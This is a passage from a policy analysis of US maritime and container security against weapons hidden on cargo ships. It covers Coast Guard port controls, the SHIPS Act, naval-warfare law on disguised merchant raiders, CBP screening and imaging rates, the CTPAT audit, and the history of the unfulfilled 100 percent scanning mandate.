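
Another set of controls covers the ports where ships have called. Coast Guard inspectors visit foreign ports, with the host country's agreement, to check whether guards control access to ships. They visited 74 of 123 maritime trading partners in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. If a port's security is poor, the Coast Guard can impose conditions of entry on ships arriving from it. For example, a ship must have kept a guard at each of its access points while in that port, which officers later check by interviewing the crew and reading security contracts and receipts. As of October 2024, the conditions applied to ships from 21 countries. They are a sensible precaution against terrorists who sneak something aboard in a poorly secured port,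 but they do very little against a captain who knows about the weapon, because the guards work for the ship.

The Coast Guard's strongest power is to refuse entry to a ship that poses an unacceptable risk. It can also expel such a ship, and the officer in charge of a port can direct how ships move through the harbour. These powers help only if someone suspects the right ship in time. GAO also found that the Coast Guard and its partners had set no measurable goals for their combined effort to secure ships and cargo, so they could not fully assess how well it works.

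If all of this fails, there is little protection left against a cruise missile. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery told The Washington Times that the United States has "almost no homeland missile defense" outside the Washington area, and that protecting all its critical infrastructure with ground-based defenses would cost too much.

### Senator Young's answer is more ships

Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, brought this threat to a wider public in July 2026 with *The hidden danger China's ships could bring to our shores* (Young, 2026). He imagines an armed Chinese cargo ship arriving in Houston, whose port area has, by his account, a quarter of US refining capacity. In his better scenario, intelligence agencies detect the weapons and the Coast Guard seizes the ship, though the port may have to close. In the worse one, nobody notices the weapons and the ship attacks the port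 from inside. He adds that the same could happen in Los Angeles or in Norfolk, home of the largest US naval base.

Young's remedy is the SHIPS Act, a bill to revive American shipbuilding. It would offer tax incentives for ships and shipyards, loosen regulation, train more mariners and expand the US-flagged international fleet to 250 ships by 2035. Young says the United States has fewer than 100 oceangoing commercial vessels, while China has nearly 6,000. In the op-ed, he proposes no new inspections, boardings or checks on arriving ships.

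The argument is partly right. A country that depends on Chinese ships will hesitate to turn them away in a crisis, when doing so might matter most, and a larger fleet of its own would make it easier to refuse them. There is also some evidence that Chinese merchant ships do other work for the state. *Chinese Cargo Ships Clandestinely Gather Signals Intelligence* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a report that some of them secretly collect electronic signals on their voyages.

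But Young overstates the evidence when he writes that naval analysts "confirm" China is retrofitting cargo ships with deadly weapons. One ship, the Zhong Da 79, prompted most of this talk. The Maritime Executive found that it trades only along China's coast and has no International Maritime Organization number, the permanent identifier that cargo ships of its size need for international voyages. In its present form, it could hardly make a routine call at Houston. Young also repeats the mistaken claim that Spiderweb's drones were in shipping containers.

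The bill is also a poor fit for the threat. Even if it works perfectly, 250 American ships in 2035 will not replace a Chinese fleet more than twenty times that size, and foreign ships will keep calling at US ports. An American ship loaded in Shanghai would still carry containers packed in China, any of which could hide a weapon. A rule against Chinese-flagged vessels would miss the thousands of Chinese-owned ships registered elsewhere. There may be good economic and military reasons to build more ships, but over the next few years the bill would do much less to defend Houston than faster intelligence work and more Coast Guard boarding teams.

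China would also need a reason to attack this way, since doing so in peacetime would start a war. Young doesn't discuss what China would gain. China would more plausibly do it during a war over Taiwan or just before one, when it might hope to delay American forces. Retired Navy Captain Jim Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the Pacific Fleet, makes that case in The Washington Times. He calls for inspections of the millions of Chinese containers already in the United States. Those inspections might find a weapon that had come ashore, but not one still on a ship.

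### When a merchant ship becomes a target

Navies usually start from the San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of lawyers and naval officers finished in 1994. It is not a treaty, but much of it reflects rules that states accept. Under the manual, a navy at war may capture an enemy merchant ship but may attack it only if it has become a military objective. A ship can become one by carrying troops, sailing in convoy with warships, resisting a search, helping the enemy gather intelligence, or carrying weapons that could damage a warship. Light arms for defense against pirates do not count. A freighter with missile launchers on deck is therefore a military objective even before it fires. If Trevithick's report is right, some Chinese cargo ships might qualify in wartime even without missiles aboard.

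Arming some merchant ships would not make every ship a lawful target. An attacker has to judge each ship by what it is doing and, in case of doubt, must presume that a civilian ship is still civilian. But critics object that arming merchant ships would "turn every ship into a target", as Rogoway summarises them, and in practice they have a point. A commander who has already lost one ship to a disguised freighter will be quicker to fire on the next freighter, and sailors on unarmed ships will be harmed by mistake.

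The wartime counterpart to customs inspection is the legal right to stop and search merchant ships. Using it can be dangerous. In November 1941, the Australian cruiser HMAS Sydney approached a ship off Western Australia that identified itself as a Dutch merchant ship. The ship was actually the German raider Kormoran, which opened fire at short range. All 645 people aboard the Sydney died.

That disguise was probably legal, if the Kormoran's captain told the truth when he said he had raised the German flag before firing. The law of naval warfare has long let warships fly false colours and pose as merchant ships as a ruse. The US Navy's legal handbook still allows this if the ship shows its true flag before going into action. A state can also openly convert a merchant ship into a warship. Under a 1907 Hague convention, the ship must carry the outward marks of a warship and have a naval commander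 and a crew under military discipline, and the state must announce the conversion as soon as possible. A Zhong Da 79 that met these conditions would be a lawful warship, even with the containers aboard.

The San Remo Manual classes firing while still posing as a civilian ship as perfidy, meaning an attack that abuses the enemy's trust in a protected status. The "covert employment" that the Pentagon describes would be perfidy if it means launching missiles from a ship still disguised as a merchant ship. Whether it is also a war crime depends partly on the result. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China and Russia have joined and the United States has not, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A missile that killed sailors in Norfolk would violate that rule, but one that wrecked an empty radar station might not. A trial is unlikely in either case, since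 none of the three countries belongs to the International Criminal Court.

These rules apply only once a war has started. A surprise attack on a port in peacetime would violate the United Nations Charter whatever flag the ship was flying, and the rules against perfidy would apply from the first shot. Until then, the United States has wide powers over foreign merchant ships in U.S. ports but very few over those on the high seas, where it generally needs the flag state's consent to board. A navy that sank a freighter there without good evidence that an attack was imminent would be breaking the law.

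## How does container inspection work, and how much does it see?

A weapon sent as ordinary freight has to get past customs, unlike a missile fired from a ship's deck. For example, workers at a foreign factory might load a container whose papers declare garden furniture bound for an American warehouse, seal it, and send it by truck to the port. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has not seen inside the container and most likely never will, but the agency knows a good deal about it before it reaches a ship.

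### Before the ship sails

The shipping line has to send the cargo details electronically to US Customs and Border Protection at least 24 hours before loading. Until the Trade Act of 2002, shipping lines submitted these details on paper as part of the manifest. The deadline matters more than the change of format because it gives officials time to keep a suspicious container off the ship.

For cargo that will stay in the United States, the importer has to send a second set of data by the same deadline. CBP introduced this Importer Security Filing in January 2009, after Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, to collect more information on high-risk cargo. The filing includes the country of origin, the manufacturer and the place where workers packed the container. According to GAO, CBP wanted the extra data mainly to stop terrorist weapons and other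 contraband. An officer can now check whether the importer's information about the furniture matches the shipping line's.

CBP's Automated Targeting System compares all this with law-enforcement and intelligence records and uses a set of rules to give the shipment a risk score. The score depends on what private companies choose to declare. In *Ports of the Future*, Lawson, Bersin and colleagues (2024) warn that manifests can be vague, misleading or fraudulent, and that bad data can make targeting useless. Their study draws on dozens of interviews, mostly with current and former CBP officials, and Bersin once ran the agency.

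Guided by CBP's screening data, Coast Guard teams made three spot checks at warehouses in the Port of New York and New Jersey and found a 60 percent deficiency rate in compliance with hazardous materials rules, according to HSToday's *Coast Guard and Partners Ramp Up Efforts Targeting Containers*. This suggests that screening can lead officers to shipments that break the rules. Because these shipments were targeted, the rate is a poor estimate for ordinary cargo.

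Staff from CBP, the Coast Guard and other agencies also review cargo data at the National Targeting Center in Sterling, Virginia. They look at shipments bound for anywhere in the country, using classified databases that officers at the ports may not have. If an intelligence agency learned that someone was smuggling a weapon of mass destruction in a container, the centre could search for matching shipments to every port. This may be the most useful part of the system against armed drones, since the same search would work for any kind of weapon, but it needs a tip to start from.

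CBP prefers to deal with dangerous-looking containers abroad. Under the Container Security Initiative, which began in January 2002, it stations officers at foreign ports. They ask the host country's customs service to scan high-risk containers with a radiation detector or an imager. If a scan looks suspicious, they ask the host to open the container. If the host refuses, CBP can issue a "do not load" order, which keeps the container off any ship bound for the United States, or let the container sail and flag it for examination on arrival. Officers at American ports can also seek a "do not load" order through the targeting centre.

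The initiative covered 61 ports in September 2024. CBO counted 453 foreign ports that load containers onto US-bound ships, but the 61 are mostly large and handled 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume in 2022. Inspectors at these ports examine a far smaller share, which Lawson and colleagues describe as a tiny fraction.

The initiative also depends on the host government's cooperation. One interviewee said that China does not let imaging equipment into its ports to scan outbound cargo. If a foreign government were sending the weapon, asking its customs service to look for it would be pointless. CBP could still keep the container off the ship or examine it on arrival, but only if screening had flagged it.

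### From the ship to the warehouse

Suppose the furniture raises no concern and the ship sails. The carrier generally has 48 hours after leaving the last foreign port to send CBP a stow plan, which shows where each container sits on the ship. CBP can use the plan to find containers that aren't on any manifest. Officers at or near the American port review the cargo data again, in case the national centre missed something.

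Once the container is ashore, CBP scans it for radiation from outside with a portal monitor, usually at the terminal exit. If the monitor sounds an alarm, officers can follow up with hand-held detectors, which they can bring inside the container, according to the Environmental Protection Agency.

Many harmless goods, such as granite and ceramic tiles, are slightly radioactive, so false alarms used to be a serious nuisance. In 2014 CBP began changing the radiation monitors' settings, and alarms at seaports fell by an average of 78 percent, according to Marine Link, a shipping news site. The monitors are the only machines that CBP uses on every container, but they cannot detect conventional explosives.

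Scanning also happens late in the journey, and a container may sit for days in parts of a port that CBP does not control before it reaches the exit. One former senior official complained to Lawson and colleagues that the policy of scanning everything on arrival had in effect "brought the bomb to Los Angeles", but conceded that there had never been a bomb.

If screening has flagged the furniture, officers can image it, for example with a mobile X-ray machine. They look for anything that does not fit the declared cargo. GAO told Congress in 2026 that CBP's large imaging machines were available for use 90 percent of the time on average in fiscal year 2024, short of CBP's 95 percent target.

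If an image looks odd, the container may go to a centralized examination station, where staff unpack the goods and search them. CBP seizes any contraband and otherwise releases the cargo. Physical examination is the only check on this route in which a person handles the goods, and it could expose almost anything, including a weapon nobody had thought to look for.

Usually none of this happens. The truck passes the radiation monitor without an alarm, and the furniture arrives at the warehouse with the factory's seal unbroken.

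### How many containers does anyone look inside?

The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) reports that CBP imaged 2 percent of seaborne containers in fiscal year 2024, far below the rates for trucks and rail cars. Lawson and colleagues put the share at about 1 percent and say that inspection rates at seaports have fallen over the past decade. The difference between the two estimates may just be rounding. The 5 percent figure that people still often cite comes from CBO's 2016 study and is out of date.

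Imaging 2 percent of 12 million containers a year produces about 240,000 images, or some 660 a day for the whole country. The drop from 5 percent makes a big plot much more likely to go undetected. In the earlier example of a hundred armed containers, with random selection and perfect recognition, the chance of missing them all is below 1 percent at an imaging rate of 5 percent, 13 percent at 2 percent, and 37 percent at 1 percent.

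CBP is buying more imaging machines. It had 405 large ones in December 2025 and has set aside more than $1 billion for new equipment and related work, according to Sabatino. But her testimony includes scanning targets only for the land border with Mexico.

The share of containers that officers open by hand is harder to establish. Szakonyi notes in *Hold up* (2026) that the government does not disclose how often it holds shipments, and a hold can mean anything from a paperwork query to a full search. Chirls writes in *Mid-term money-saver* that CBP "physically inspects" 3 to 5 percent of containers at ports, but gives no source.

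That number is hard to reconcile with a 2 percent imaging rate if officers open only containers with suspicious images. It might include containers opened for other reasons, such as agricultural checks, but more likely it is the old imaging figure relabeled. The share of containers opened for security searches after imaging must be below 2 percent, and probably well below it, because most images presumably show nothing wrong.

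About 98 percent of containers arrive without CBP imaging their contents. The old claim that 95 percent go unchecked is therefore too low if only looking inside counts as a check, but too high if screening and radiation scanning also count.

In a 2004 rebuttal, summarised in Marine Link's *The 5% Myth* (2004), CBP said that it used X-ray and radiation equipment on "all cargo that presents a risk to our country". According to GAO, CBP's performance requirements still include a similar standard, which is to inspect 100 percent of the commercial vehicles and containers it designates as high-risk.

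CBP can meet this requirement whether it images 5 percent of containers or 2 percent, because it decides which ones are high-risk. A perfect score means that officers followed up on every container that screening flagged, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous ones screening missed.

### A chain of checks built around a nuclear bomb

Fear of a nuclear bomb shaped most of these programmes, but according to Lawson and colleagues, no one has ever intercepted a nuclear or radiological weapon in the global supply chain. Officers have found plenty of drugs, and over time CBP came to use much of the same equipment against smugglers. To show Congress that imaging works, Sabatino cited narcotics, undeclared cash and hidden passengers.

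The system's origins matter for drones because they affect how well the checks back each other up. Officials describe the checks as layers, which suggests that each can catch what the last one missed. That is partly true for a nuclear weapon, since the radiation monitor might still detect it if screening clears the container.

A conventional weapon gets no such second check, because CBP normally images a container only if screening has flagged it, and usually opens it only if the image looks suspicious. Every one of these steps therefore has to succeed for the weapon to be found.

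Suppose, for illustration, that screening flags half of all armed containers, officers spot the weapon in half of the images of armed containers they see, and hand searches never fail. If CBP imaged every container, half of the armed ones would get through. Because CBP images only flagged containers, three in four would get through. Better imaging machines wouldn't help catch the half that screening fails to flag, because those containers are never imaged.

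Several teams screen each shipment, but the officers abroad, the national centre and the unit at the American port all work from much the same declarations. Lawson and colleagues make the general point that errors based on shared information tend to repeat, so a shipment that gets past one team is likely to get past the next. Secret intelligence is the main exception, because it doesn't come from the shipper.

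CBP also stops containers for reasons unrelated to weapons. It enforces more than 500 laws and regulations for 47 government agencies, and tariffs and forced-labour rules take up more of its attention than they once did. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a crackdown on importers headquartered abroad, and traders told Szakonyi that holds had risen sharply since. One glass importer waited 17 days for officials to inspect a single container. Nine other containers on the same bill of lading had to wait too, and the company's charges came to nearly $45,000.

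Tariff checks could catch drones by accident, since an officer who opened a container to check the duty on garden furniture would be unlikely to miss a load of armed aircraft. But CBP aims these checks at companies that may be dodging tariffs, and an attacker would have good reason to pay the duty to avoid inspection.

### Companies that CBP trusts

Screening also marks some cargo as safe. The main programme is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which CBP started in November 2001. Companies join voluntarily and agree to meet security standards, which require them to control who can enter their warehouses, check their employees and business partners, and follow strict procedures for container seals. In return, they can expect fewer inspections and faster processing.

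A company first sends CBP documents about its security. If CBP accepts them, the company becomes "certified" and qualifies for some benefits. Within a year, CBP specialists are supposed to visit the company's premises and, if it is an importer, at least one of its foreign suppliers. A company that passes becomes "validated", and one with unusually good security can reach a third tier. The higher the tier, the more CBP may lower the risk score of the company's shipments. CBP is supposed to repeat the validation every four years.

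The programme had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, and its members accounted for more than half of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. It has 157 staff, about one for every 70 members. Checking foreign suppliers is especially difficult in China, which does not permit CTPAT validations, according to one of Lawson and colleagues' interviewees. Where validations are not permitted, CBP has to trust more of the supply chain without checking it.

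A January 2026 GAO audit of CTPAT found that 480 members, about 4 percent, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. About half of the incidents concerned drugs, and two-thirds of the 480 members had only one incident each. Members can be involved without being guilty, because a shipping line counts as involved if a smuggler uses one of its ships.

Those 2,200 incidents were about 1 percent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, though CTPAT members bring in half of the country's imports. This comparison makes CTPAT look better than it should, because the total consists mostly of parcels, not containers. Some 81 percent of all incidents involved express delivery firms.

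The figures for sea carriers are less impressive. CTPAT sea carriers were involved in 654 incidents, out of about 10,700 for all sea carriers. That is about 6 percent, but the share is only approximate because the two counts come from different records. CBP also inspects CTPAT members' cargo less often, so it would find fewer problems even if members were no more careful than other carriers.

CBP's records are also poor. The log GAO used contained only incidents that headquarters staff had spotted, not those that field offices found or companies reported themselves. Staff entered records by hand, and 39 percent of them did not describe what officers had seized. Recorded incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, largely because headquarters began logging more kinds of seizure.

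CBP was also inconsistent about punishing members. In one case, it took no action after a company had an incident in 2021 and suspended the company only two years later, after dozens more incidents. GAO could not determine how many members CBP had suspended or removed because the data were too unreliable. DHS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, which include keeping better records and setting clear rules for when to act.

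CTPAT still has value. A company that guards its warehouse and checks its seals is harder for outsiders to misuse, and every shipment CBP can safely ignore leaves officers more time for the rest. But the lower risk score is justified only if the company controls what goes into its containers. The benefit of joining is also modest, because most non-members' containers pass through without a search too. One senior CBP official told Lawson and colleagues that maritime firms now see little reason to join.

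### Rotterdam and King Abdullah Port

Other large trading economies use many of the same methods. Shipping lines that carry containers to the European Union from distant ports also have to send cargo data 24 hours before loading. The EU has its own trusted-trader scheme, and since 2012 it and the United States have recognised each other's members. The main difference is that the EU has no equivalent of CBP, and each member country's customs service decides which containers to image or open.

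The Dutch service, which covers Rotterdam, has the plans that differ most from the American approach. Like CBP, it aims to scan all cargo for radiation, but it also wants to replace selection by risk with "100% inspections based on state-of-the-art technology", and says that parts of this already work at Rotterdam. Lawson and colleagues draw on the service's own publications, which are better evidence of its aims than of how many containers it images.

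In Asia, they single out King Abdullah Port, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, as having more inspection capacity than American ports. They describe Saudi Arabia as one of the few countries that put security far ahead of the speed of trade. The country handles only a fraction of the imports that the United States does, so it can accept delays that would cause an outcry in Los Angeles.

They conclude that the United States inspects a smaller share of containers than many other countries do. Its 2 percent rate therefore seems to reflect a choice about cost and delay at least as much as the limits of the machines.

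### Nobody has measured how well it works

Cargo security also lacks the measurable goals that GAO found missing from ship security. In the same January 2025 report, GAO concluded that DHS had not fully assessed whether its layered approach is effective, though this does not mean that the layers fail.

The official plan for the transport sector, published in 2015, lists five activities that bear on the maritime supply chain, none with a numerical target. One is to assess security risks "periodically" at foreign ports that ship cargo to the United States, but the plan doesn't specify which risks or how often. In June 2024 the Coast Guard, which is responsible for this part of the plan, counted three of the five activities as complete but acknowledged that it had documented no progress towards the wider goal since 2018. Its officials said they had been waiting for the White House to replace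 a 2013 policy directive, which it did in April 2024. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to set measurable goals and use them.

GAO found that the Coast Guard and CBP cooperate well. Officials at nearly all of the 16 field units it contacted described shared aims, a clear division of work and regular exchanges of information. This cooperation is useful, but both agencies can still miss the same container.

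The Congressional Research Service points out that CBP's seizure data don't separate drugs found through imaging from those found by dogs or informers, so it is hard to tell how much each method contributes. CBP can learn from thousands of real drug cases, but it has no comparable record of armed drones in shipping containers and would have to test its risk rules with exercises and invented shipments.

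## Why was the full-scanning mandate never carried out?

In 2007 Congress ordered CBP to image every container, which would mean CBP no longer had to rely on screening to pick the right ones. The order is still law, but CBP images only about 2 percent of seaborne containers.

### What Congress ordered

Congress called for full scanning in the SAFE Port Act of 2006 but set no deadline. It added one in a 2007 law based on the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Under the rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, a container loaded onto a ship abroad "shall not enter the United States" unless it "was scanned by nonintrusive imaging equipment and radiation detection equipment at a foreign port" before loading. The rule applies to containers loaded on or after July 1, 2012, and exempts military cargo.

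The Secretary of Homeland Security can extend the deadline by two years, and renew the extension every two years after that, by certifying to Congress that at least two of six conditions exist:

- Scanning systems "are not available for purchase and installation".
- They do not have "a sufficiently low false alarm rate for use in the supply chain".
- They "cannot be purchased, deployed, or operated at ports overseas", for example because a port has no room for them.
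- They "cannot be integrated, as necessary, with existing systems".
- Using them "will significantly impact trade capacity and the flow of cargo".
- They do not "adequately provide an automated notification of questionable or high-risk cargo".

The condition about trade is easy to meet because stopping every container for a scan almost inevitably slows cargo, though whether it does so "significantly" is debatable. A secretary then needs only one more condition, and the law sets no limit on renewals.

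Congress also did not say who should do the scanning or pay for it, as GAO pointed out in a 2009 audit. CBP cannot make a foreign port scan containers. It can only refuse the port's containers. In fiscal year 2008, 611 foreign ports sent containers to the United States. Refusing containers from every port that wasn't ready by the deadline would have cut off most of the country's container imports, so foreign governments had little reason to believe that the United States would do it.

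### The pilot at seven ports

The 2006 act also required a trial at three ports. CBP, the State Department and the Energy Department set up the Secure Freight Initiative, which began scanning in October 2007. They chose three small ports to satisfy the act and added larger ones to test the system under heavier traffic. GAO published the results up to May 2009.

| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 | Share imaged in the pilot |
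|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, United Kingdom | 20,687 | 56% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |
| Salalah, Oman | 55,053 | Had not started |
| Singapore | No figure | Withdrew before starting |

The small ports did fairly well. They handled little or no cargo being transferred between ships, and CBP officers in the United States could view images from Pakistan alongside the targeting data. Honduran customs officials wanted to continue scanning because the images also helped them find drugs.

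Even there, no port reached 100 percent. Containers that came to Southampton by train had to be trucked to the scanner, which cost about $60 each. The terminal operator paid for this until April 2008, when the arrangement ended and so did the scanning of rail cargo. British customs lent the project 12 officers but withdrew them after six months because the work kept them from other duties, such as looking for drugs. Rain ruined a radiation detector at Southampton, and extreme heat caused equipment problems at Qasim.

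Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals, and Busan at one of eight. Officials at both ports worried that radiation from the imagers might harm drivers and dockworkers, so they made passage through the machines voluntary. According to CBP officials, most of the containers that were scanned were ones CBP had already marked as high-risk, so the pilot added little to normal practice at these ports.

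Large ports also handle a lot of transshipment cargo, which comes off one ship to be loaded onto another. Port officials told GAO that it made up about half of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah. These containers don't come in through the port's gate, where a scanner could check them. Someone would have to truck each one to the scanner and back before its next ship left. CBP's acting head testified in 2009 that no proven technology could scan them.

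The scanning machines were probably fast enough. A scan took three to five minutes on average, so one lane working around the clock could handle roughly 290 to 480 containers a day. Hong Kong sent about 2,450 a day to the United States, which would take six to nine lanes if traffic were perfectly even. Finding room for the lanes and getting the containers to them would be harder.

The rates of 3 and 5 percent are therefore weak evidence about what a large port could do if its government wanted to. GAO concluded that the feasibility of full scanning remained "largely unproven", not that full scanning was impossible.

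However, the rates for the small ports may overstate the pilot's success, because a scan counted even when the image was poor. GAO's auditors watched trucks in Hong Kong drive through the imager too quickly to produce a clear picture. CBP officers at Long Beach showed the auditors similarly unclear images from other pilot ports, including one that left out a third of the container.

By 2012 CBP had cut the programme from six ports to one, according to GAO. FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect all inbound* reported in 2016 that Pakistani customs and local staff at Qasim, the remaining port, were still scanning everything bound for the United States while CBP officers watched by video. CBP had just started a similar operation at Aqaba in Jordan. Both ports had a very high threat, little traffic, spare land and a government that wanted to protect its trade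 with the United States. Few of the ports that matter most to American trade meet these conditions.

### Extended in 2012, 2014 and 2016

DHS decided well before the deadline that it would not meet it. In 2009 its officials told GAO that they planned a blanket extension for all foreign ports. They had considered a port-by-port approach, but CBP estimated that each site survey would take about two weeks, and DHS concluded that it did not need the surveys.

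Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, notified Congress of the first extension in May 2012. She cited the effect on trade and the lack of space at foreign ports to route cargo through scanners, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Few members of Congress objected. Lawmakers had already accepted, in a report accompanying the department's 2010 budget, that full scanning was not feasible "at least for now".

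Her successor, Jeh Johnson, cited the same two grounds more bluntly in 2014. In a letter quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*, he called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of taxpayers' money even in the long term. He told his staff to make a "better, good-faith" effort to meet the law's underlying aims, for instance by scanning more high-risk cargo abroad.

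Johnson extended the deadline again in 2016, to 2018. Officials gave much the same reasons as before, along with diplomatic and environmental obstacles. Todd Owen, who ran CBP's field operations, told Congress that no X-ray system he had seen could pick out anomalies by itself. That objection has probably weakened the most, because image-recognition software has improved enormously in the past ten years.

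It is unclear whether each secretary since 2018 has formally renewed the extension, or on what grounds. The rule was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026, with its 2012 deadline unchanged. Because it bars unscanned containers unless an extension is in force, the department must have either kept renewing the extension or stopped complying with the rule.

The mandate seems to get less attention in Washington now, too. *Transportation Security*, a Congressional Research Service background report for the current Congress, describes the risk-based system in its section on ports but doesn't mention the mandate. A 2018 law deals with scanning at American ports. It requires the department to ask for proposals at least every five years for better ways to scan cargo there, and allows trials at up to four ports.

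### Why checking on arrival costs less

In its 2016 study, CBO compared the mandate with several ways of imaging more containers after they reach the United States. Its cost estimates cover ten years and are in 2015 dollars.

| What inspectors would image | Where | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of containers (practice in 2016) | US ports | $1.3 billion |
| 10 percent | US ports | $1 billion to $2 billion more |
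| All containers | All 74 US container ports | $4 billion to $8 billion more |
| 99.7 percent | The 32 busiest US ports | $4 billion to $7 billion more |
| All containers | The 121 busiest foreign ports | $12 billion to $22 billion |
| All containers | All 453 foreign ports | $22 billion to $32 billion |

CBO estimated that scanning containers at all 453 foreign ports would cost $150 to $220 per container. Those figures imply about 146 million containers over the decade. At that volume, imaging every container on arrival would cost roughly $35 to $65 each, including what CBP was already spending.

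Much of the difference comes from small foreign ports. The 332 least busy ones load only 3 percent of US-bound containers, or about three a day each on average. Each port would still need a scanner and people to run it. Requiring shippers to send those containers through one of the 121 busiest ports instead would save about $10 billion, but shippers would have to pay for the detour.

CBP's own rough estimate from 2008 put the cost at about $20 billion, assuming 2,100 scanning lanes at $9.7 million each. These lanes would also have been underused. At the traffic of the time, the average lane would have handled about 13 containers a day, although a single lane can handle hundreds.

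But even the 121-port plan would cost far more than imaging everything at 74 American ports, probably partly because CBP already has officers, machines and legal authority at home and doesn't have to negotiate for them.

Other countries might also demand that American exports be scanned before departure. Officials from the European Commission and Honduras told GAO they might do so. CBO estimated that such demands could raise the cost of scanning at all foreign ports to between $37 billion and $63 billion. Imaging containers when they arrive in the United States would give other countries less reason to make these demands.

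Scanning containers on arrival cannot keep a weapon off the ship, which could defeat the purpose of the inspection if the weapon is a nuclear bomb. It would leave mainly the harbour and anything close to it exposed to drones, because officers could still find a weapon bound for a target far inland.

### Supporters and opponents

The mandate's supporters suspected that DHS had never really tried to carry it out. In 2010 three House Democrats, Bennie Thompson, Edward Markey and Jerrold Nadler, demanded a port-by-port list of the barriers and a schedule for carrying out the law, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010). DHS may have been right that full scanning was a bad idea, but it had not done the analysis to show this. The 2006 act required CBP to analyse whether it could extend full scanning to more ports, yet GAO reported in 2012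 that CBP still had not assessed whether full scanning was feasible. CBP had not compared costs and benefits either, because, its officials said, the law required the scanning anyway.

Janice Hahn, a Democrat whose California district included the Port of Long Beach, argued in 2016 that suitable technology already existed. She also thought the department was discouraging companies from investing in better scanners because it seemed determined not to buy them. She had proposed paying two American ports to test full scanning, which was sensible because a successful test would have given Congress better evidence than further debate.

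Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014* reports cost estimates ranging from $200 million to at least $16 billion. The low figure seems implausible, since the pilot alone had cost the government about $100 million by mid-2009.

Tom Coburn, a Republican senator, accepted in 2014 that full scanning might not be viable, but he wanted something better than scanning 2 to 4 percent of containers. He argued that $16 billion was not much to spend when an attack on a major port could cost $1 trillion. If an attack would cost that much, scanning would be worth the $22 billion to $32 billion that CBO later estimated if it cut the chance of an attack over ten years by about 2 to 3 percentage points. But GAO cites a range of $58 billion to $1 trillion for the cost of an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. At $58 billion, scanning would have to cut the chance by at least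 38 points, which is very implausible.

Trade bodies opposed the mandate from the start. In 2014 about 70 business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told Johnson that it was impractical and "does not actually improve security". Two years later more than 100 trade associations urged the department to ask Congress for a repeal. Their objections are to be expected, since their members would bear much of the delay and expense. The claim about security is also too strong, because looking inside more containers would surely find some things that CBP now misses, as CBO acknowledged.

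Foreign governments gave GAO a better version of the argument, which is that inspectors who have to scan everything have less time for the containers that look dangerous. The withdrawal of British customs officers from Southampton is a small example. At three pilot ports, GAO also saw CBP officers reading images without any targeting information, because the containers were scanned before their cargo data arrived. Officers who don't know what a container is supposed to hold will find it harder to notice that something is wrong.

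Other countries also resented the rule, which they saw as something Washington had imposed on them for its own benefit. The European Parliament called for its repeal in May 2008. A month later, the members of the World Customs Organization unanimously backed a resolution warning of delays and congestion. American diplomats told GAO that they could not discuss farm exports or chemical rules with some governments without hearing about container scanning.

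In 2009 four international terminal companies proposed a compromise in which they would buy and run the scanners for containers arriving by truck and recover the cost through fees. CBP officials disliked the plan because terminal operators earn money by moving containers quickly and might not look at the scans carefully enough. That worry was reasonable, although under the plan US government staff would have read the images. The offer also excluded transshipped containers, so it would not have met the law's requirement.

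### Trucks, cars and trains

Congress tried again at the land borders, where it did not need foreign ports to cooperate. The *Securing America's Ports Act* (2020), which became law in January 2021, is softer than the 2007 law. It requires CBP to produce a plan to image all commercial vehicles, passenger vehicles and freight trains entering by land by 2027, but it does not bar unscanned vehicles from entering.

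CBP has made progress, but it will not reach full scanning by 2027. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the share of commercial vehicles CBP imaged rose from 16 to 27 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and the share of passenger vehicles from 2 to 8 percent. In February 2025, only 52 of the 153 large machines on order were fully working, and CBP did not expect to finish installing the rest until December 2029. The full order is only about a third of the 434 machines that CBP's own plan calls for to cover both borders completely.

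CBP's inspection-equipment programme received more than $2.1 billion in fiscal years 2019 to 2024, so money was not the main obstacle at first. But construction became much more expensive than planned. CBP's estimate for installing one truck scanner rose from $1.3 million in 2020 to $4.1 million by 2023, and in late 2024 it expected to need between $4.2 million and $9.7 million for each remaining one. Some crossings needed new power and data lines or whole command centres. Officials at all four border field offices that were using the new machines said they did not always have enough staff to run them and read the images.

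The plan for scanning passenger vehicles leaves out nine crossings on the Mexican border. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) found that these crossings carry nearly 40 percent of that border's passenger traffic. They include San Ysidro in California, the busiest of all, where CBP says it has no room for the scanners in front of the inspection booths. The gap matters less for a full-size container, which would come through the truck lanes, but a van or a large car can also carry drones.

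GAO found that CBP has never clearly defined "high-risk" in its requirement to inspect all high-risk vehicles and containers, a more basic problem that also affects seaports. Officials told the auditors that they did not report results because they were unsure how CBP had meant to measure them. Yet the department has long defended its refusal to scan everything by saying that it examines all high-risk cargo. A senior CBP official told the Senate in 2014 that the figure was 100 percent, which is hard to evaluate without a clear definition.

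### What this means for a mandate aimed at drones

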